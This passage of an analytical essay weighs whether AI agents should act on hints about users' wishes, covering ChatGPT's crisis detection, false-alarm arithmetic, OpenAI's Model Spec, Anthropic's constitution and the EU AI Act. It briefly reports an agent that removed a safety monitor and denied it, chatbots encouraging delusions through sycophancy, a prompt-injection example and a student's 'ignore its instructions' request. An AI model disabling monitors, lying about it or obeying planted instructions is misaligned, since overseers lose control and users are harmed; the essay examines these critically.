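In late October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common distress was and how much the updated model had improved. Clinicians compared the updated model's responses with GPT-4o's in conversations chosen to be difficult.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Undesired responses compared with GPT-4o |
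|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% fewer |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% fewer |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% fewer |

eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* calculates that, out of 800 million weekly users, about 1.2 million talked to ChatGPT about suicide each week and about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures don't imply that ChatGPT caused the distress.

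OpenAI's headline estimate was a 65% to 80% drop in responses that fell short of its standards, which was larger than the clinicians' figure. But that comparison was with the August version of GPT-5 and relied on OpenAI's own definition of a good response. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of responses, so even experts often disagree about whether a reply was right.

The results still support the decision to move distressed users away from GPT-4o, since clinicians judged the newer model better on each kind of distress. They are much weaker evidence about whether the router picked the right conversations. Most objectors were complaining that it treated ordinary sadness as a crisis, and OpenAI didn't publish how often that happened.

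### Late 2026: longer memory and missed alerts

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a different approach, in which ChatGPT looks for warning signs that build up during a conversation rather than reacting only to the latest message. In rare, high-risk cases, another model also writes short notes on earlier conversations, and OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time. ChatGPT can then treat an ordinary-looking request more carefully if the user showed signs of suicidal thoughts the day before. The account doesn't mention switching models, so it's unclear how much OpenAI still relies on the router.

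OpenAI reports that safe responses "improved by 50%" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it gives no starting rate, and it tested hard cases. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the notes. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but if the notes caused an overreaction in one chat in a hundred, the average preference would barely change.

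OpenAI has been more open with users about its safety check on cybersecurity and biology requests. On a help page in mid-2026, it described a visible notice with the option of retrying on a faster model, and promised that the control "will not silently switch models". The same notice might suit a distressed user less well, since "we think you may be in crisis" could alarm someone who has only had a bad day at work. But ChatGPT could show that a different model had answered without commenting on the user's mental state.

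OpenAI also lets users choose in advance a trusted person for ChatGPT to contact in a crisis, so it doesn't have to ask for permission during the crisis. But Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone already in crisis might struggle to set this up.

The system also misses people in danger. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Testers posed as teenagers in crisis on accounts linked to a parent. Their conversations lasted up to an hour and triggered no parental alert, even though some messages stated the danger explicitly. A few staged conversations can't establish how often alerts fail, but they show that a company can annoy users by reacting to harmless sadness and still fail to respond to plain statements of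 danger.

### When the literal answer is dangerous

The best argument for acting on hints comes from research on chatbots as therapists. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), Moore and colleagues tested how models respond to people with serious mental health problems. Some of the test messages implied suicidal intent by mentioning a distressing event and then asking a factual question, and some chatbots simply answered the question.

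A chatbot that does this has answered the question correctly but has seriously erred by inferring too little about the person. A friend who heard the same two sentences would set the question aside and ask whether the person was all right. An agent that kept to the stated task until the user explicitly replaced it would give the answer, which is a strong objection to applying that rule everywhere. Users in this position are also the least likely to correct a literal reading, because it gives them what they asked for.

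The warning in these messages comes from what the person says, and it would be just as serious in a flat tone with perfect spelling. The medical experiments changed the tone and kept the content the same. A model could therefore learn to respond to implied danger without becoming more sensitive to exclamation marks. Moore and colleagues also found that chatbots encouraged delusional thinking, probably because of sycophancy. A warmer manner wouldn't have fixed either fault, and the problems remained in larger and newer models of the time.

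The inference is still uncertain, because many people who ask a factual question after mentioning bad news have no thought of harming themselves. But a chatbot can respond to the bad news first, ask how the person is, and hold back the risky detail. A user who had no such thoughts would lose a little time and may be irritated.

### How many false alarms a missed crisis is worth

A missed crisis can end in someone's death, while most false alarms are a nuisance. But crises are rare, so false alarms affect many more people. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

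Suppose that 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, are in a suicidal crisis, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector's two rates are invented for illustration.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 |

Only about 12% of the flagged users are in crisis. Among 800 million users, the detector would raise about 8 million false alarms a week and miss 120,000 people in crisis. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 740 of the users who aren't in crisis.

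A 12% chance is still high enough to justify a mild response. If we choose the action with the highest expected utility, responding to every flag is worthwhile when one missed crisis is worse than about seven and a half false alarms, which hardly anyone would doubt. This assumes that the response always helps. If it helps only one in ten of the people in crisis who receive it, one missed crisis must be worse than about 74 false alarms. Giving a helpline number would still easily be worthwhile.

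Stronger responses, such as telling a parent or calling the police, can damage a family or badly frighten someone if the alarm is false. If staff have to read every flagged conversation, false alarms may keep them from reaching real emergencies in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. A false alarm can also lead to a later miss, because a user who was lectured for being sad may not mention it next time.

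The agent writing the quarterly report could face a smaller version of this choice if its user types, "this report is killing me". Nearly everyone who writes that is tired of the report. The agent should respond with a sentence of sympathy and offer to take over the dull parts, which would still let the user say if things are worse than that. Stopping work to recite emergency numbers would be absurd, unless something the user said earlier gave the words a different meaning.

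Asking a question can separate many of the false alarms from the real ones. Suppose ChatGPT gently asks each flagged user how they are, and 80% of those in crisis and 5% of the others give an answer that suggests a crisis. That leaves 1,080 people in crisis and about 500 who aren't, so a user who gives such an answer has a 68% chance of being in crisis, compared with 12% for all flagged users. This is much better evidence for deciding whether to involve another person. But 270 people in crisis would have said they were fine, which is a good reason to include the helpline number with the question instead of waiting for the answer.

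## What developers' rules and the law say about inferred wishes

Most of the evidence so far concerns how well an agent can guess what a user needs. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave, and both cover what a model may do with such a guess. European law also restricts some systems that infer people's emotions.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. A new version, released on 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". By itself, that could sound like permission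 to act on users' hints.

OpenAI's Model Spec firmly limits how far a model may act on inferred wishes. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that criticises two kinds of model. One follows instructions only literally and so fails in cases its users didn't anticipate. The other "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and replaces the user's judgment with its own. OpenAI's example is a user who is about to send an angry email and might regret it. The model can point this out, but it must not treat its prediction that the user will reconsider as the user's decision.

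A new part of the Spec covers context such as memories and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays invoices automatically should check with the user when a supplier's bank details change. A request made in one situation also doesn't become a lasting preference, so asking for one page before today's call doesn't mean the user wants one page every quarter.

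The previous year's version, OpenAI (2025), has detailed rules for agents, and Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. The 2025 text requires an agent and its user to agree on which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent lists the dates, hotel area and a $4,000 budget for approval before booking anything. The agent must then keep to the agreed scope, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest, unless the original user or developer explicitly approves a change.

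A user's hint may help define an agent's task at the start, but it can't widen the task later. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the scope as based on "explicit or implicit agreement". If a user asks for "the usual quarterly report", the agent can take last quarter's format as agreed without asking about every table. The agent would need explicit approval to drop that format halfway through.

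Hints have more influence over an agent's style than over its goal. The Spec ranks its default rules, and context alone can override the weakest ones, which OpenAI calls guidelines. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Only an explicit instruction can change the defaults one level up. These two levels roughly match the difference between adjusting an agent's manner and changing its goal.

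The 2025 version also covers messages that might make an earlier request irrelevant. When it is unclear whether they do, the model should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies. For the board-call remark, this favours continuing the full report.

But OpenAI also wants its models to avoid trivial questions and to assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want. When a user's intent is unclear, the models should make a safe guess if they can, state their assumptions and ask where appropriate. An agent that can take actions should be more careful, because a misunderstanding could cause irreversible harm.

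On sycophancy, the 2025 version compares the model to a conscientious employee, who doesn't say yes to everything but respects the user's final decision. The new version adds that users can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An agent may therefore shorten its messages because a user seems tense, but it shouldn't describe the revenue more favorably for that reason.

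These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company admits that the models "do not yet fully reflect" them. Constantin notes that, a week before the release, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published on 21 January 2026, describes the values and character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI mainly gives its models rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

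Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". This requires Claude to consider what the person is asking for now, the goal behind the request, and any unstated standards they expect it to meet. For the quarterly report, the immediate request is forty pages, the goal is probably a well-informed board, and an unstated standard might be that the figures match the accounts. An agent would be reading the request too literally if it knew the report was for the call but delivered it too late because nobody had told it to finish in time, and too liberally if it replaced the forty pages with one.

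Claude should also respect people's right to make their own decisions and care about their wellbeing, including in the long term. These aims can conflict. If a user mentions that they have been up all night with the report, concern for their wellbeing is a reason to offer to take over the remaining tables, but not to shorten the report, because its length is their decision. Anthropic also rules out sycophancy and encouraging reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection.

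Waiting for a person to answer can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Anthropic suggests that Claude look for ways to ask its question and keep working, or to make its choices clear and easy to reverse. Claude should be most willing to stop for confirmation just before a potentially destructive action. After the board-call remark, the agent could ask whether the report is for the call and meanwhile write a section the user will need either way.

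### The board call under both documents

Neither company discusses a case quite like the board call, so the table is an interpretation of their rules.

| What the agent might do | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten its progress messages | Allowed, since style should adapt to the user | Allowed, as an unstated standard |
| Ask whether the report is for the call | Appropriate, if the answer would change the work | Appropriate, preferably while the work continues |
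| Offer a one-page summary | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Add a one-page summary without asking | Doubtful, because the user hasn't approved the extra work | Probably allowed, if the full report isn't delayed |
| Silently replace the report | Not allowed | Too liberal a reading |

The documents differ most over the unrequested extra page. Suppose the call starts in twenty minutes, the user isn't answering, and the agent is almost sure they need a summary. OpenAI's 2025 rule on scope has no exception for helpful surprises, and OpenAI counts even the time and money spent generating text as a possible side effect. Few users would object to an extra page, though. Anthropic's approach relies more on Claude's judgment, which makes the page easier to justify but harder for the user to predict.

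Both companies leave open the hardest question, how sure an agent must be before it acts. Unlike Horvitz's rule, their rules set no probability threshold and no way to weigh an interruption against a mistake. Neither company says how an agent should treat a user who ignores a proposal. If the agent offers one page and hears nothing for ten minutes, the user may be content with the original plan or may not have seen the message.

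### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data is personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or voice. The words of a message aren't such a characteristic, so an agent that infers a user's anger only from typed text appears to fall outside the definition.

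The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 support this reading. Under them, inferring emotion from the content of a text is not biometric, but inferring it from keystrokes (the way a person types) is. A sudden run of typing mistakes is harder to classify. An agent that sees only the finished message, mistakes included, is probably still reading text, while a program that timed the pauses between keys to detect stress would probably be using biometric data.

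The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If an agent writing a quarterly report listened to an employee's voice and changed its plans because they sounded anxious, the company using it could be breaking the law. The ban apparently doesn't stop the agent from drawing the same conclusion from the employee's typed messages.

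The sentence that contains the ban doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission limits the ban to such data based on text elsewhere in the Act. Its guidelines don't bind the courts, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban more broadly.

Outside workplaces and schools, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but treats it as high-risk and requires those who use it to tell the people affected. In the guidelines' example, a call centre may use voice analysis to track its customers' anger but not its employees'. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until as late as December 2027, but not the ban in workplaces and schools.

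The reasons given for the ban seem to apply to typed text too. The Act's preamble mentions doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, differences in how people express emotion across cultures and situations, and the imbalance of power between employers and staff. Outsiders also misread emotion in text, and an employer who can search an agent's logs for irritated staff has much the same power as one who analyses their voices. The best argument for treating text differently is that people choose their words and can keep their feelings out of them more easily than out of their voices. European data protection law still applies when a company stores an inference about an identifiable user's mood.

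### The case for acting on an inference

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tests of unstated requirements assume that an agent should work out what people need and provide it. OpenAI's announcement makes a similar assumption, but OpenAI's rules are far from allowing an agent to silently change a goal.

The argument is that an instruction reflects only what the user knew when they gave it. Someone who ordered forty pages on Monday didn't know that the call would move on Thursday. An agent that follows Monday's instruction exactly may produce something the user can't use. Stating every wish also takes effort and skill. Users who are tired or find it hard to write in English will leave more unsaid, so an agent that needs everything spelled out serves them worst.

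Critics can answer that even an accurate prediction isn't a decision. A woman who is 95% sure that her neighbour would lend her his car still doesn't have his permission to take it. The user may also have reasons the agent can't see. The forty pages might be for the auditors, who need them whatever the board does.

Defenders can reply that people don't always need permission first. Doctors treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because they presume the patient would agree. This is a good reply, but it supports only limited action. The doctors can't ask, delay would do harm, and they should do only what can't wait. An agent that can't reach its user just before the call is in a similar but less serious position. It could reasonably write a summary alongside the report, but this reasoning wouldn't justify abandoning the report, or acting without permission if the user was answering messages.

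### The case for asking

The second position treats a cue as evidence of what the user wants, but not as consent to change the goal. Even if the agent is nearly certain, the user still has to give consent. Horvitz's rule and *CLEAT* would let an agent act without asking once it was sure enough, but someone who cares about consent would still want it to ask before changing the goal. Asking also lets the user correct a wrong proposal in a few words. In tests with changing tasks, agents that asked usually did better than one that never did, though poor questions could make the results worse.

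The main objection is that people often agree without thinking. OpenAI's 2025 Spec warns that too many confirmations could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". The agent would then have a record of consent to a change that the user never considered. A proposal can also give the user the idea, much as irrelevant advice led Excel users in the Lumière studies to try features.

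Suppose 30 out of 100 proposals are wrong, and a user approves half of all proposals without reading them. If the user catches every mistake in the proposals they do read, 15 wrong changes still get through, but all 30 would have if the agent hadn't asked. A better way to deal with approval without reading is to ask rarely and keep the original task as the default. For example, the agent could say, "I'll carry on with the full report unless you'd like one page for the call first." A user who ignores that message gets what they asked for, whereas an agent that said "I'll cut this to one page unless you object" would treat silence as approval.

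### The case for keeping to the stated task

Parts of OpenAI's approach come close to the third position, especially the 2025 rule that an agent must keep to the agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants models to follow a chain of command instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its reasons are human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

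A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Claude's new constitution*, reports that some people prefer OpenAI's approach for a different reason. They fear that a model trained to have long-term goals could conclude that it should escape human control for the greater good. An agent that follows only its current instructions would have less reason to do so. A model that overrides users for the sake of their long-term wellbeing would be following similar reasoning on a smaller scale.

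The main everyday benefit of having an agent change its goal only when told to is predictability. A user can complain about the board, make a joke or mention a meeting without wondering what will happen to the report. It is also easier to establish who made a mistake. If the wrong document arrives, the user and the agent's developer can check the instruction, but if the agent acted on a hint, they may disagree about whether there was one.

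Keeping to the task can also protect privacy, because an agent that doesn't respond to moods doesn't need to record them. Anthropic's list of swear words in Claude Code shows how easily a company can start keeping such records. An inference could also reach the wrong people. KIberblick describes an example from the new Spec in which a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. Guesses need at least as much care, since they may be wrong. An agent that adds the comment "shortened because you seemed stressed" to a shared report has disclosed its guess to the whole finance department.

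The last argument is that an agent that revised its goals in response to hints would be easier to manipulate. Agents read emails and web pages written by strangers, some of whom plant instructions there. The 2025 Spec gives such text no authority by default. In one of its examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with a request to forward private data, and the agent should point out the request and not comply. A planted hint, such as "the board never reads past page one", is harder to notice than an order like that because it looks like ordinary background.

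The strongest objection to strict literalism is that no task is ever fully stated. "Write the quarterly report" doesn't specify the language, currency or readers, so the agent has to infer what the user wants from the start. Strict literalism would also let a chatbot answer a factual question from someone who had just implied that they were suicidal.

Someone who holds the third position can accept both points. Filling a gap in a request is different from overriding something the user specified, and this user specified a full report. Danger to life can justify an exception, and OpenAI's Spec has separate guidance on self-harm. The agent can still tell the user about a problem. It can write, "The full report will be ready at about four", which is a fact about its own work and requires no guess about what the user wants. A user who needs something before the call then knows to ask for it.

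### When someone else set the task

All three positions are harder to apply when the person typing didn't set the task. Suppose the finance director ordered the report, and the director's assistant writes, "ok, the board call moved to 3". The assistant is probably a reliable source for the time of the call, but that doesn't give them any say over what the board will read.

An agent that acts on inference has to decide whose wishes it is inferring. The director's assistant may want the job finished early so that they can print it, while the director wants every table. Asking is still sensible, but the agent needs to ask the right person. The assistant can confirm that the report is for the call, but only the director, or someone the director has authorised, can agree to a different report. A hint from the assistant isn't enough, and even an explicit "make it one page" may not be.

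OpenAI's 2025 rule fits this case well because it requires approval from "the original user or developer". Anthropic also allows for users who have authority over some parts of a project but not others. Both approaches require the agent to know who wrote each message, but in a shared chat it may see only messages from one account.

The task may also come from a developer the user never meets. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a mathematics tutor to give hints without revealing the answer, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should keep guiding the student step by step. If the student instead writes "I'm so done with this", the tutor has good reason to slow down or give a bigger hint, since either would still help the student learn. Giving the answer would change the goal, which the student can't authorise by asking outright,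 let alone by sounding fed up.

Such a rule can also work against the user. A shop could tell its agent to keep offering a subscription to customers who are plainly trying to cancel, and an agent that always put the developer first would do so. Both companies let developers restrict what an agent does, but not turn it against users' basic interests. Even if a customer hasn't said "stop" and has only sent shorter messages after each offer, the agent can at least tell them that it can't cancel the subscription here, so that they can try elsewhere.
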